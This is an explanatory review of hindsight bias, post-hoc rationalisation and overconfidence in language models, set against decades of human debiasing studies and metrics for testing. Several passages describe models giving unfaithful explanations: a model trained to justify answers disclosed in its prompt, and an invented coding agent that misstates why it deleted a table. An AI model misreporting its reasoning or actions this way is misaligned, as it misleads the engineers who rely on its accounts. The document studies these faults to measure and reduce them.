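# Reducing post-hoc rationalisation and overconfident after-the-fact explanations in language models

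## What after-the-fact explanations are and why language models produce them

An after-the-fact explanation is an account of why something happened, given once the outcome is known. Historians and accident investigators write such accounts. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write many too, explaining why a bank collapsed, why the answer to a physics question is A, or why last night's update broke a website. These accounts are fluent and many are true, but a model can write an equally fluent one when nobody could have foreseen the event, or when the reasons it gives had nothing to do with the answer.

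Psychologists studied hindsight bias and post-hoc rationalisation in people long before language models existed. Hindsight bias means judging an outcome to have been more predictable than it was because one now knows that it happened. Post-hoc rationalisation means giving reasons for a conclusion already fixed, as if those reasons had produced it. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), a preprint, lists debugging and model evaluation among the tasks that may benefit from less post-hoc rationalisation by models, since an engineer who trusts an invented reason will fix the wrong thing.

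### What the model has to explain

Some after-the-fact explanations are about events in the world. For example, a user tells a model that a regional bank failed in March and asks why. (This example and the one about the coding agent below are invented.) The model replies that the bank held long-dated bonds, interest rates rose and depositors left, so the collapse was only a matter of time. The causes may be false; perhaps the bank held no such bonds. Or the causes may be right but "only a matter of time" wrong, if a dozen other banks had the same bonds and equally nervous depositors in February and survived. The standard for judging that second error is what a well-informed forecaster could have said in February.

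If a model picks option C and a user asks why, the model's reply is a claim about how it arrived at C, and that claim can be wrong even when C is correct. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the answer. Much of the research on faithfulness concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer.

*Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026), also a preprint, describes a test model deliberately trained to reason backwards. Its training prompts disclosed the answer and asked for plausible reasoning to go with it. One puzzle asks how many swaps would make the string 10001111001110 alternate between ones and zeros, and the prompt discloses the answer, −1, which means it is impossible. That answer can be justified: the string has eight ones and six zeros, and an alternating string of fourteen digits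 needs seven of each. A model could write out this argument with every line valid and still give a false account of how it reached −1, because it took the answer from the prompt.

The remaining case is a model explaining its own past actions. An agent is a model that acts through tools, for instance by running commands or editing files. Suppose a coding agent deletes a database table, the website goes down, and the user asks what went wrong. The agent answers that it misread an ambiguous instruction and should have heeded a warning. The log may show that the agent never opened the file containing the instruction. The warning may have appeared only after the deletion, in which case the agent is blaming itself for ignoring something it had not yet seen. Here at least the log shows what the agent did and when, though often not why.

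### Three faults that come apart

People often confuse overconfidence, a third fault, with the other two. A model's verbalised confidence is the probability it states, in words or numbers, that its answer is right. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with "80% sure" are correct. An overconfident model is right less often than its stated confidence implies.

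A true explanation can be overconfident. Suppose a model that diagnoses broken pumps blames a worn seal every time with 99% confidence, and is right in seven cases out of ten. In those seven cases, the explanation is true. If the model reached it from evidence about the seal, it isn't a rationalisation, and there is no hindsight bias because the model has made no claim about what anyone could have predicted. Now suppose a model answers C because the user hinted at C, then writes, "Possibly C, given the date of the treaty, but I am not certain." The doubt may be well judged, but the treaty played no part in the answer. A method that only adds hedges can therefore improve calibration without removing any invented reasons.

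People can show hindsight bias without offering any explanation. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, a review of the psychological research, describe a voter who gives Barack Obama a 60% chance of winning the presidency in August 2008 and, after the victory, puts the August chance at 80% or more. Learning from the result is not itself a fault. Roese and Vohs say it depends on which point in time the judgement is about. A doctor should use a new X-ray to plan treatment, but should not blame a colleague for missing a tumour that became unmistakable only on the later film. Hindsight bias and overconfidence can also reinforce each other. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats underestimating how much one had to learn as a form of overconfidence, since a past that seems free of surprises can be a sign that many lie ahead.

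The correctness of a model's answer does not reliably show whether its stated reasoning is faithful. *FaithCoT-Bench* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models (LLaMA 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on questions of logic, fact, mathematics and biology. Two experts labelled each chain as faithful or not. Of 790 correct answers, 185 came with an unfaithful chain. Of 393 wrong answers, 189 came with a faithful chain, meaning one that accurately recorded the mistaken reasoning. The experts attributed about 42% of the unfaithful chains to post-hoc reasoning and nearly all the rest to steps that did not connect. Nobody can observe the model's internal process directly, so the experts relied on signs in the text, such as skipped steps, and would presumably have missed a smooth enough rationalisation.

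### Two findings about people

In the classic experiment on outcome knowledge, *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal, along with four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence reporting one of the outcomes as what had happened, so three of the four received a false report. All the students then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the passage. Students with no report put a British victory at 33.8% on average, while those told that the British had won put it at 57.2%. For a Gurka victory, the corresponding figures were 21.3% and 38.4%. In all 24 such comparisons, across four stories, students who were told an outcome had happened rated it as more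 probable than students with no report did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Fischhoff then told a fresh group of 80 students to answer as they would have done had they not known what happened. Their answers are hindsight estimates in the strict sense: probabilities that people give after learning the outcome, when someone asks what they would have predicted. A foresight estimate is the probability given before the outcome is known, and the hindsight shift is the hindsight estimate minus the foresight estimate for the same outcome. Here it came to 9.2 points, so the instruction to disregard the outcome had removed very little. (Later attempts to remove the bias in people are a subject of their own.)

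Students also rated how much each fact in the passage mattered, on a seven-point scale, and these ratings are the result most relevant to explanations. The same fact could look like a cause or a detail depending on which outcome students believed had happened. The statement that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.78 among those who believed the British had won and 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkas had won.

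Hindsight bias in people is well known and looks real, but its size in one set of stories is a poor guide to its size in another. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an open-science group's register of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021 with 890 participants, found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in a preregistered replication also titled *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference; pooling all comparisons gave 0.12. The other failure also examined depressive symptoms and reports its result in almost the same words, so the two may not be independent. However, Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler (2022), in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, found the bias both when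 the same people judged twice and when separate groups judged once. Roese and Vohs had already noted more than 800 papers on the subject.

*Verbal Reports on Mental Processes* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a shop study in which people invented reasons for their choices. Posing as consumer researchers, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality and why. People preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied it, usually with a worried glance at the interviewer. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people in this situation consider what would plausibly make someone like a pair of stockings, rather than remembering how they decided. They think of knit, sheerness and weave, but not position on a table, because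 it doesn't seem a plausible reason.

If that is right, an outsider should guess a person's reasons about as well as the person can report them. Nisbett and Bellows tested this. Women read a job applicant's file and then said how facts such as her looks or her academic record had influenced four judgements of her. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would influence these judgements. The two sets of answers correlated at between 0.77 and 0.99. Reports about the judgement of intelligence were also accurate (a correlation of 0.94 with the real effects), but the outsiders' guesses were just as accurate (0.98). This suggests people could be right about their reasons because the common theory happened to be right.

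Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some of their subjects may have denied an influence because it sounded silly and they didn't want to look foolish, and that the planted factor was often only one of several causes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual reading of the stockings study confuses the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. This argument may defend introspection, but it does not make the shoppers' stated reasons a better explanation of why they chose the right-hand pair.

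### How a model comes to write such explanations

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the whole text so far, including the user's question and what it has already written, to compute a probability for every possible next token. It then selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose the text now ends with "The answer is C because". Every word of the explanation will depend on a text that already gives C as the answer. In the human writing that models learn from, an argument for C is a far more natural continuation of that phrase than an argument for A. Models do sometimes continue with "although, on reflection, C is wrong", but they are more likely to defend C.

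In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest a version of this idea to explain why models sound surer than they should. They conjecture that once a model has committed to an answer, it generates the explanation that makes that answer most likely, which makes it sound assertive. They compare this to choice-supportive bias, people's tendency to favour an option because they have already chosen it. Their experiments did not test the conjecture.

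The experiments did establish the gap that the hypothesis is meant to explain. The researchers took GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, all old models by now, and calculated each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities. They then showed people the models' explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared the two on discrimination, which is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of its average level. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, the models' internal scores ranked the right one higher about 75 to 78% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People who had read the models' ordinary explanations did so about 59 to 60% of the time. The models' probabilities therefore contained a usable signal of doubt, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

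Steyvers and colleagues also offer a second hypothesis, which could be true alongside the first. Developers commonly refine a model by showing people several candidate replies, recording which one they prefer, and adjusting the model to produce more replies like it. If people prefer long, detailed, confident explanations, the model will learn to write them whether or not the answer warrants them. This hypothesis is also untested, since the study did not compare models with and without such training, but one of its results makes the hypothesis more believable. Longer explanations raised readers' confidence in the answer without making them any better at telling right answers from wrong ones than readers who saw only the answer and how sure the model was. A rater who scores replies by how convincing they feel would therefore reward length.

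Asking a model to reason before it answers does not guarantee that the answer came from the written reasoning, because the model may have computed the answer first. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), another preprint, uses the term "pre-committed answer" for an answer that the model's computation has settled before the chain of thought begins. The suspicion that this happens comes from earlier experiments in which researchers removed the chain or replaced it with an incorrect one, and on some tasks the model still gave the same answer. Removing the chain is the weaker test, since a model may use the chain when it is present but still be able to reach the answer without it. An unchanged answer after an incorrect chain is stronger evidence that the answer did not depend on the written reasoning.

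## Debiasing methods tested on people

Fischhoff told people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, but this removed very little hindsight bias, so psychologists looked for stronger methods. Some of these only tell people about the bias. Others give people a task, usually to think of reasons or outcomes they would otherwise skip, and these have worked better. The experiments mostly measured probabilities and confidence. None checked whether the reasons people gave had produced their judgements, so the results are much more relevant to hindsight bias and overconfidence than to post-hoc rationalisation.

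### Warnings and instructions

The easiest remedy to try is a warning. Fischhoff tested this in 1977 with factual questions. Blank et al. describe how people who learned, for example, that the story of Aladdin originated in Persia and not in China remembered having been more confident in that answer than they had been. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that neither urging people to work harder nor explicitly warning them about the bias reduced it. Gordon Wood's attempts to reduce the same kind of bias in 1978 also largely failed.

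A juror in a negligence case must judge how foreseeable an injury was while knowing that it happened. *I Knew It All Along* (Conklin, 2022) reviews the instructions that researchers had tried on mock jurors. Telling them that hindsight is always 20/20 and that they should think of all the ways the event might have gone differently had no effect, and neither did an instruction in a patent study to avoid using hindsight. In a study about a negligent auditor, a short definition of hindsight bias failed, but a longer text worked. It listed things the auditor could not have known, such as a deepening recession, and described using them against him as unfair.

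Conklin suspected that the warnings had failed because jurors read them after the case. He recruited 132 people online, gave each one of two short cases, and showed half of them a warning before the case. In one case, a student making a prank video jumps out at his roommate with a fake gun, and the roommate's grandfather has a heart attack. Averaged over both cases, people put the likelihood that the defendant's behaviour would lead to injury at 56.0% without the warning and 41.9% with it. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.007), but the evidence from the other case alone, about a political rally, was much weaker (p = 0.073).

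This result is weaker than it looks because nobody in the study judged the cases without knowing about the injury. If people who didn't know would have said 42%, the warning removed the bias, but if they would have said 55%, there was hardly any bias to remove and the warning made people underestimate a real risk. The warning also said that people "tend to overestimate" such likelihoods, and the obvious way to comply is to give a lower number. No group received the same warning after the case, so the study doesn't show whether timing mattered, and the auditor text that worked did come afterwards.

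Asking people to imagine someone else's ignorance has given similarly uncertain results. In *Taking a naïve other's perspective to debias the hindsight bias*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2021) showed people blurry pictures that slowly sharpened until they could name the object. People then watched the same sequence again and judged when they had first recognised the object, and when a naive peer or a naive child would. Thinking of a peer sometimes removed the bias, while thinking of a child produced the opposite error. Han and colleagues suspect that people applied a rule that adults know best, without accepting that they had once been naive themselves.

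### Explaining how it could have gone otherwise

Paul Slovic and Fischhoff had more success in 1977 with a writing task. Their participants judged how predictable the results of scientific studies had been. Some first had to write briefly how they would have explained a result that did not occur, which greatly reduced the bias, according to Koriat and colleagues. Roese and Vohs offer a possible explanation. Learning an outcome brings to mind the facts that fit it but not the others, so the outcome comes to seem inevitable. Explaining a different outcome brings some of the other facts back to mind.

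*Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (Arkes, Guilmette and colleagues, 1988) tested the method on 194 neuropsychologists. One group read a case history and estimated the probability of three diagnoses. Other groups did the same after being told which diagnosis was correct. The symptoms were consistent with several conditions, including alcohol withdrawal and Alzheimer's disease. Some of the clinicians had to give a reason why each diagnosis might be true before making their estimates, and they showed less hindsight bias than those who did not. Roese and Vohs note that some bias remained, despite the paper's title. Still, a very small task reduced the bias in professionals judging cases in their own field.

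Results from legal studies are less consistent. Mock jurors who ranked the likelihood of alternative outcomes showed less bias. The reviews disagree about a 1997 study with practising judges. Roese and Vohs list it among the method's successes, while Conklin says the method made no difference.

Imagining an alternative can also strengthen hindsight bias. Roese and Vohs give the example "If she had trained harder, she would have won the match." Mentioning a victory that did not happen ought to make the defeat look less inevitable. But the sentence also supplies a neat reason for the defeat (she didn't train enough), and a satisfying cause tends to strengthen the bias. Anyone who asks for alternatives therefore needs to check whether they also explain the actual outcome, as answers to "What should she have done differently?" are likely to do.

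### Listing reasons against one's own answer

Psychologists have tried much the same remedy for overconfidence. Koriat and colleagues gave paid volunteers two-choice questions, such as whether the Sabines were part of ancient India or ancient Rome. For the first ten questions, they chose an answer and stated a probability, from 50% to 100%, that it was right. For ten more, they first listed in a grid every reason they could find for and against each answer.

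Overconfidence, measured as average stated confidence minus the percentage of correct answers, fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8. Most of the drop came from higher accuracy, which rose from 62.9% to 66.9%, while average confidence fell from 72.0% to 69.7%. The rise in accuracy, taken by itself, could have been due to chance.

A second experiment, with 200 participants, tested whether people had simply tried harder when they had a grid to fill in, or had warmed up by then. Everyone chose an answer, wrote one or two reasons, then stated their confidence. Writing one reason for the chosen answer barely changed overconfidence (9.8 points to 9.4), which counts against the idea that effort alone helps. Koriat and colleagues infer that people think of supporting reasons anyway. Writing one reason against the chosen answer lowered overconfidence from 7.4 points to 5.2. That drop was too small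 to rule out chance, but calibration improved significantly, as measured by the average squared gap between stated probability and the share of right answers.

People found the contrary reason hard to produce. Eleven of the 66 people asked for one wrote only or mostly supporting reasons, and the main analysis left them out. Asking for one reason of each kind did not help significantly either. In that group the contrary reason was often just a qualification of the supporting one, such as "though I may be misremembering" (an invented example). Another 44 people did the task in reverse order, giving a reason for each answer before choosing, and this made no difference.

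In the grids from the first experiment, people's confidence in an answer correlated with how strong they thought the reasons for it were (0.56), but hardly at all with the strength of the reasons for the answer they rejected (0.03). So the exercise may have lowered confidence in general without getting people to consider the contrary evidence when deciding how confident to be in each answer.

Practice with feedback can work about as well. *Reasons for Confidence* also describes training in which people answered 200 questions in each of 11 sessions and learned after each session how well calibrated they had been. On questions of similar difficulty, their overconfidence fell from 6.3 points to 2.0. Nearly all of the improvement followed the first round of feedback, and it did not carry over to tasks with different content. People had probably learned to lower their confidence ratings only for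 that kind of question.

### The opposite, or any plausible alternative

The phrase "considering the opposite" comes from Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston's 1984 study of people with firm views on capital punishment. Such people usually find more fault with a study when its results go against their views. Telling them to be as unbiased as possible did not help. It helped to tell them to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if its results had favoured the other side. This instruction gives people a specific check to make, whereas "be unbiased" leaves them to find their own bias, which most of them don't believe they have.

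Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, found that the alternative need not be the opposite, provided people find it plausible. They studied the explanation bias, in which people who explain why an imagined outcome might happen come to think it more likely, even though they know it is imaginary. In the clearest of their three experiments, 115 baseball followers read about the seven teams in a division early in the 1993 season and estimated the chance that the Montreal Expos would finish first. The average estimate was 46% among people with nothing to explain and 69% among those who had just explained an Expos victory.

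Other participants explained an Expos victory and then a victory by a second team. Their estimate for the Expos came back down to 45% when the second team was the St. Louis Cardinals or a team of their own choosing, and was 51% when it was the Chicago Cubs. Explaining a far-fetched alternative did not reduce the bias. When the second team was the Florida Marlins, a new club that almost everyone expected to finish last, the estimate stayed at 64%, statistically no different from the estimate of participants who explained only an Expos victory.

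Hirt and Markman also tested whether people who explain two outcomes simply settle on a judgement between them. In another experiment, 307 students read files on two firefighters and judged how a taste for risk relates to success in the job, on a scale from 1 (strongly negative) to 13 (strongly positive). The files contained no such relationship. Students who explained nothing averaged 8.2, those who explained a positive relationship 10.1, and those who explained a negative one 5.9. If people settled between the two outcomes, students who explained a negative relationship and then no relationship should have given lower ratings than those who explained a positive relationship and then no relationship. But all six combinations of explanations averaged between 8.2 and 8.9, with no significant differences among them.

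Students who had explained two relationships were just as confident in their estimates as everyone else, so confusion doesn't explain the result either. When they justified those estimates, they mentioned relationships they had not explained as often as ones they had. Hirt and Markman conclude that people realise from a plausible second explanation that the matter is less settled than they thought, and then consider further possibilities by themselves. In a third experiment, about a school football match, explaining both a narrow win and a convincing win by the same team was enough to return people's estimates to the level of the group with nothing to explain, even though the facts they remembered still favoured that team.

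These three experiments are good evidence about how a single explanation influences people and how to reduce that influence. However, they all used open questions or future events, so nobody had learned a real outcome. A known outcome may be harder to disregard than an imagined one.

### Why asking for many alternatives can backfire

*When Debiasing Backfires* (Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker, 2002) found that asking people for more alternatives helped less. The study gave 79 students Fischhoff's story of the war between the British and the Gurkhas. Some students read the story without an ending and estimated how likely one side was to win. The others learned who had won and estimated the chances they would have given the winner had they not known. Before answering, some of this second group listed 2 thoughts about how the other side could have won, some had to list 10, and some listed none. The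 hindsight shifts in the table are the differences from the first row.

| Group | Average probability for the winner | Hindsight shift |
|---|---|---|
| Not told who won | 48.3% | – |
| Told who won, no list | 58.2% | 9.9 points |
| Told who won, 2 thoughts | 54.3% | 6.0 points |
| Told who won, 10 thoughts | 68.0% | 19.7 points |

In one experiment, listing more thoughts doubled the hindsight bias. In an earlier experiment, 56 students estimated how likely it had been that the losing side would win. Students who weren't told the result put the chance at 55%. Those who knew the result put it at 45% after listing two thoughts and 24% after listing ten.

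Sanna and colleagues explain this by ease of retrieval, the idea that people judge partly by how hard it is to think of something. In an older experiment, people who recalled 12 occasions on which they had been assertive rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled 6, despite having twice as much evidence. Twelve occasions are hard to recall, and people seem to have reasoned that a truly assertive person would not struggle. Similarly, a student who struggles to think of an eighth way the Gurkhas could have won may conclude that there weren't many. Students who had to list ten thoughts rated the task's difficulty at 6 on a seven-point scale, against 3 for the short list, and the harder they found it, the more probable they judged the actual result (a correlation of 0.78).

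A simpler explanation is that the later items on a long list are probably worse. One student suggested assassinating the British commanders, and someone who has to resort to such ideas might reasonably conclude that the Gurkhas had few good options. Other experiments by the same researchers help separate the feeling of difficulty from the quality of the list. For *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, people considered the US presidential election of 2000 or a college football match and wrote down either 4 or 12 ways the result could have been different. The longer list made the bias worse, except among people who attributed the difficulty to their own lack of knowledge, for whom the trend was reversed. *Accessibility experiences and the hindsight bias* found that people who contracted their brow muscles while considering alternatives, as people do when they concentrate hard, rated the known outcome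 as more likely than people who did not. The feeling of effort therefore seems to matter independently of the length of the list. Conversely, listing many reasons for what did happen made it seem less likely.

Roese and Vohs advise asking for no more than two or three alternatives. That is sensible for avoiding the backfire, but the experiment with the Gurkhas is weak evidence that listing two alternatives reduces the bias. The group with the short list did not differ significantly from the group with no list, or from the group that never learned the result. With about 20 students in each group, the experiment could barely detect the ordinary bias of 9.9 points and had little chance of detecting a reduction of a third.

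The finding also seems to clash with *Reasons for Confidence*, where people did best when they had to write down every reason they could find. But those people had no quota and stopped when they ran out, after about three reasons per question on average, so they may never have reached the point where the search became discouraging. If so, the harm may come from demanding more alternatives than a person can easily find, though no experiment described here has tested that directly.

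### Imagined failures and second estimates

Two further methods are popular in organisations and in forecasting. One is the premortem, in which a team about to adopt a plan supposes that it has already failed, and each member writes down why. It draws on a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, who called the technique prospective hindsight. People gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain to have happened than when they treated it as only possible. The certainty seemed to matter more than the shift from future to past. However, the finding concerns the number and kind of reasons people gave, and does not show that the reasons were more accurate.

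In a premortem, people explain one imagined outcome and no other, as they did in the task that made the Expos seem more likely to be champions. A premortem should therefore make failure seem more likely, whether or not it is likely. That may be a useful correction for a team that has talked itself into a plan, but a team with realistic expectations could become too pessimistic. The experiments on second explanations suggest that having the team explain a success as well could prevent this.

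In 2009, Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig published a method for estimating quantities such as the year of a historical event. A person writes down an estimate, assumes it is wrong, thinks of a few reasons why, decides whether those reasons suggest it is too high or too low, and then makes a second estimate. The final answer is the average of the two.

Suppose the event happened in 1850, and someone says 1820 at first and 1870 on reflection. The estimates are off by 30 and 20 years, but their average, 1845, is off by only 5 because the errors lie in opposite directions and partly cancel. If the second estimate is 1830 instead, the average is 1825, which is closer than the first estimate but not the second. The average's error is never larger than the mean of the two errors, and the large gains come when the estimates fall on either side of the right answer. Guessing again tends to repeat the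 first mistake, and in Herzog and Hertwig's experiment it helped less than the reasoned second estimate did. Roese and Vohs count the study among the successes of considering the opposite, but the method does not require people to become less biased, because much of the gain comes from averaging.

### How far the evidence goes

Experts seem to need these methods too. Roese and Vohs report that a 1991 meta-analysis found less hindsight bias among experts, but that a larger one from 2004, which defined expertise more tightly, found no relation. The size of the bias varies so much between sets of materials that a reduction of a few points in one experiment is weak evidence that the method will work as well in another. The ratings below are therefore based mainly on whether a method has worked in more than one setting and against a proper comparison group.

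| Method | Assumed mechanism | Strength of the human evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Warning people or urging more effort | People who know about the bias can correct for it | Weak. Most attempts failed, and Conklin's positive result has no group that was ignorant of the outcome |
| Imagining a naive person's view | People set aside what they now know | Weak. Results are mixed and sometimes overshoot |
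| Explaining how another outcome could have occurred | Neglected facts come back to mind | Moderate to good. The method reduces hindsight bias but seldom removes it, and results in legal settings are mixed |
| Considering the opposite when judging evidence | People hold both sides to the same standard | Good for biased evaluation of evidence, which is not the same as hindsight bias |
| Listing reasons against one's answer | Contrary evidence gets some weight | Moderate. A full list helped clearly, a single reason only slightly |
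| Explaining any plausible alternative | People see that the matter is open and consider more possibilities | Good for predictions, from three experiments by Hirt and Markman. Implausible alternatives fail |
| Listing many alternatives | People read difficulty as a sign that few alternatives exist | Moderate evidence of harm, mostly from one group of researchers |
| Premortem | Treating failure as certain prompts more reasons | Moderate for the number of reasons, weak for better judgement |
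| Averaging with a reasoned second estimate | Errors in opposite directions cancel | Moderate for numerical estimates, little on hindsight bias |

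## Measuring hindsight, overconfidence and invented reasons

Hindsight, overconfidence and invented reasons need separate measures, because a remedy can reduce one without affecting the others. The first two are easier to measure, since a tester needs little more than the numbers in a model's output. To detect invented reasons, the tester usually has to change something, such as the question, the reasoning text or the model's internal state, and see whether the answer changes.

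### The hindsight shift

Fischhoff had to compare separate groups of students because people cannot forget an outcome when asked to. The same language model can be tested with and without the outcome in separate conversations, since it keeps nothing between conversations unless a developer has given it a memory.

The tester describes a situation and asks for a foresight estimate of a particular outcome, in a fresh context (a new conversation with nothing else in it). In a second fresh context, the tester gives the same description, adds that this outcome happened, and asks for the hindsight estimate. The tester does this for every possible outcome, reporting each in turn as the one that happened, and averages the differences:

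hindsight shift = average over all outcomes of (hindsight estimate − foresight estimate)

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow a merger (the case and its numbers are invented). Without knowing the result, a model gives approval 60% and rejection 35% in separate contexts, so the figures need not add up to 100. The model is also told the result and asked what probability it would have given that result beforehand. Its answer is 68% when told that the regulator approved the merger and 41% when told that the regulator rejected it. The shifts are 8 and 6 points, an average of 7.

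A tester who tells the model about only one outcome can mistake another effect for hindsight. For example, any extra sentence about the regulator might make the model rate approval 8 points higher, regardless of its content. If the tester tried both outcomes, the model's rating of the reported outcome would rise by 8 points for approval and fall by about 8 for rejection, so the average shift would correctly be near zero.

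The model must not already know the result. If a tester asks about the 2008 US presidential election, the supposed foresight estimate already contains hindsight, and the measured shift will probably be too small. Invented cases avoid this problem, and so do events that happened after the model's training data ends. The tester also needs many cases and several runs of each. *BAIT* (Fettach and De Bie, 2026), a benchmark of biased writing in the news, found that current models gave different outputs for identical queries even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness.

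The tester should also check the foresight estimates against what really happened, because a small shift does not mean that the estimates are accurate. A model that answers 50% to every question has a shift of zero. An instruction can even push the shift below zero if it makes the model give low numbers whenever the prompt includes an outcome, much as people overcorrected when they imagined a naive child's view. These precautions apply to any remedy, including asking the model for several estimates at once.

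### One hindsight test on twenty models

Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 pairs of prompts per bias. They set the prompts in 200 management scenarios, such as a clinical operations manager deciding whether to go ahead with a drug trial, and had GPT-4o fill in the details.

In the hindsight test, a model reads about a quantity that independent evaluators have estimated, along with their verdict on it in words. The model must judge what their estimate was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. The second version of the prompt also gives the true value, which the evaluators did not know. The model shows hindsight bias if its answer moves towards the true value.

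The score is the difference between the two answers' distances from the true value, divided by the larger distance. For example, if the true value is 80% and a model answers 40% before learning it and 60% afterwards, the distances are 40 and 20 percentage points and the score is 0.5. A score of 0 means the second answer was no closer, and a score of 1 means it matched the true value.

All 20 models had positive scores, averaging 0.33, while random answers scored 0.01. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest score, 0.53, but Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 0.17. Llama 3.2 1B had the lowest, 0.12, but this very small model failed to choose any option in a third of the tests, so its low score isn't evidence of good judgement.

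This is good evidence that a known result generally influenced how language models of that period judged what others could have estimated. It is less clear how much of the movement was a mistake. If the evaluators were competent, the true value is itself evidence about what they estimated. For example, if a defect rate was in fact 80%, inspectors who called it "high" probably meant something nearer 80% than 40%. The score counts all such movement as bias, so it may overstate the problem. This objection applies less to the hindsight shift, which concerns the model's own forecast from the same description. The scores are not percentage points, so they can't be compared with Fischhoff's results. All 20 models date from 2024 or earlier.

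### Hindsight in written explanations

A model can also show hindsight without stating a number, as in the invented bank example, where the collapse was "only a matter of time". Counting such claims requires rules for what qualifies. BAIT, which covers nine kinds of passage that may bias a reader, includes some for hindsight. A passage qualifies if it presents a known outcome as having been obvious beforehand and so hides the uncertainty that existed at the time. Typical signs are claims that something was inevitable, blame such as "they should have known", and a list of early warnings that leaves out the reasons people had for doubting them.

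"It was obvious from the beginning that the policy would fail" counts as hindsight bias under the rules. The label doesn't apply to a passage that describes how analysts disagreed at the time, gives reasons from both sides and adds that the critics turned out to be right. Unsupported claims about causes go in a separate category.

Two trained annotators applied the rules to 50 English news articles. Of the nine categories, hindsight had the highest agreement on whether an article contained it, with a kappa of 0.63 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But it had the lowest agreement on which words expressed it, with an overlap score of 0.33 out of 1. Counting explanations that contain hindsight is therefore more reliable than counting hindsight phrases.

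Using a model as the annotator is riskier. Fettach and De Bie gave six current models a one-line definition of each category and ten annotated articles as examples. In the final human labels, 11 of the 50 articles contained hindsight. The models found it in 7.5 on average, and Claude Opus 4.8 in only 1.7. A tester who used a model like that to check whether a new prompt reduces hindsight could conclude that the prompt works only because the model missed most of the hindsight. The models were not given the full rules and might do better with them.

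The annotated articles were news stories, so annotators might agree more or less often on explanations written by models. Annotators also can't tell from the text alone whether an outcome was predictable. For example, "It was always going to collapse" may be a fair description of a bridge built with half the steel it needed.

### Confidence

To measure overconfidence, a tester needs to know whether the model's explanations are right. One way to do this is to plant faults in working software, then ask the model what caused each failure and how sure it is.

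The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where a right explanation counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. An explanation given with 95% confidence scores 0.05² = 0.0025 if it is right and 0.95² = 0.9025 if it is wrong. A model that always gives a probability of 50% scores 0.25.

Expected calibration error measures only calibration. The tester groups explanations with similar stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and the share of correct explanations in each group, and averages these gaps, giving larger groups more weight. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.

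AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination as the probability that a randomly chosen right explanation has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Steyvers and colleagues used AUROC to compare models' internal scores with readers' judgements.

In the invented example below, a model explains ten software failures and gets six right. It is 95% sure of five explanations, four of which are right, and 85% sure of the other five, two of which are right. In the other rows, the explanations stay the same and only the model's stated confidence changes. In the last row, the model checks the logs before stating its confidence. It then rates five explanations at 90%, all of which are right, and the other five at 30%, one of which is right.

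| Stated confidence | Average confidence | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% for five, 85% for five | 90% | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| The same, lowered by 30 points | 60% | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.71 |
| 60% for all ten | 60% | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 90% for five, 30% for five | 60% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.92 |

Lowering every confidence score by 30 points halves the calibration error and improves the Brier score. AUROC does not change, because the explanations are still ranked in the same order, so an engineer who can check only three of the ten is no better at choosing which three. Giving 60% every time is even more misleading, because it produces perfect calibration and a better Brier score than the original answers without any information about which explanations are right.

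A prompt that tells a model to be humble can easily have this effect, and a tester who reports only calibration can't tell the effect apart from a real improvement. AUROC alone ignores the level of confidence, so the first two rows have the same AUROC even though the first overstates the model's success rate by 30 points. It is therefore best to report all three.

Calibration error also depends on how the tester groups the explanations. If all ten explanations in the second row were in one group, average confidence and the share of correct explanations would both be 60%, and the error would drop from 0.15 to zero. With five explanations in a group, one different result changes the share that are correct by 20 points, so a real test needs hundreds of cases.

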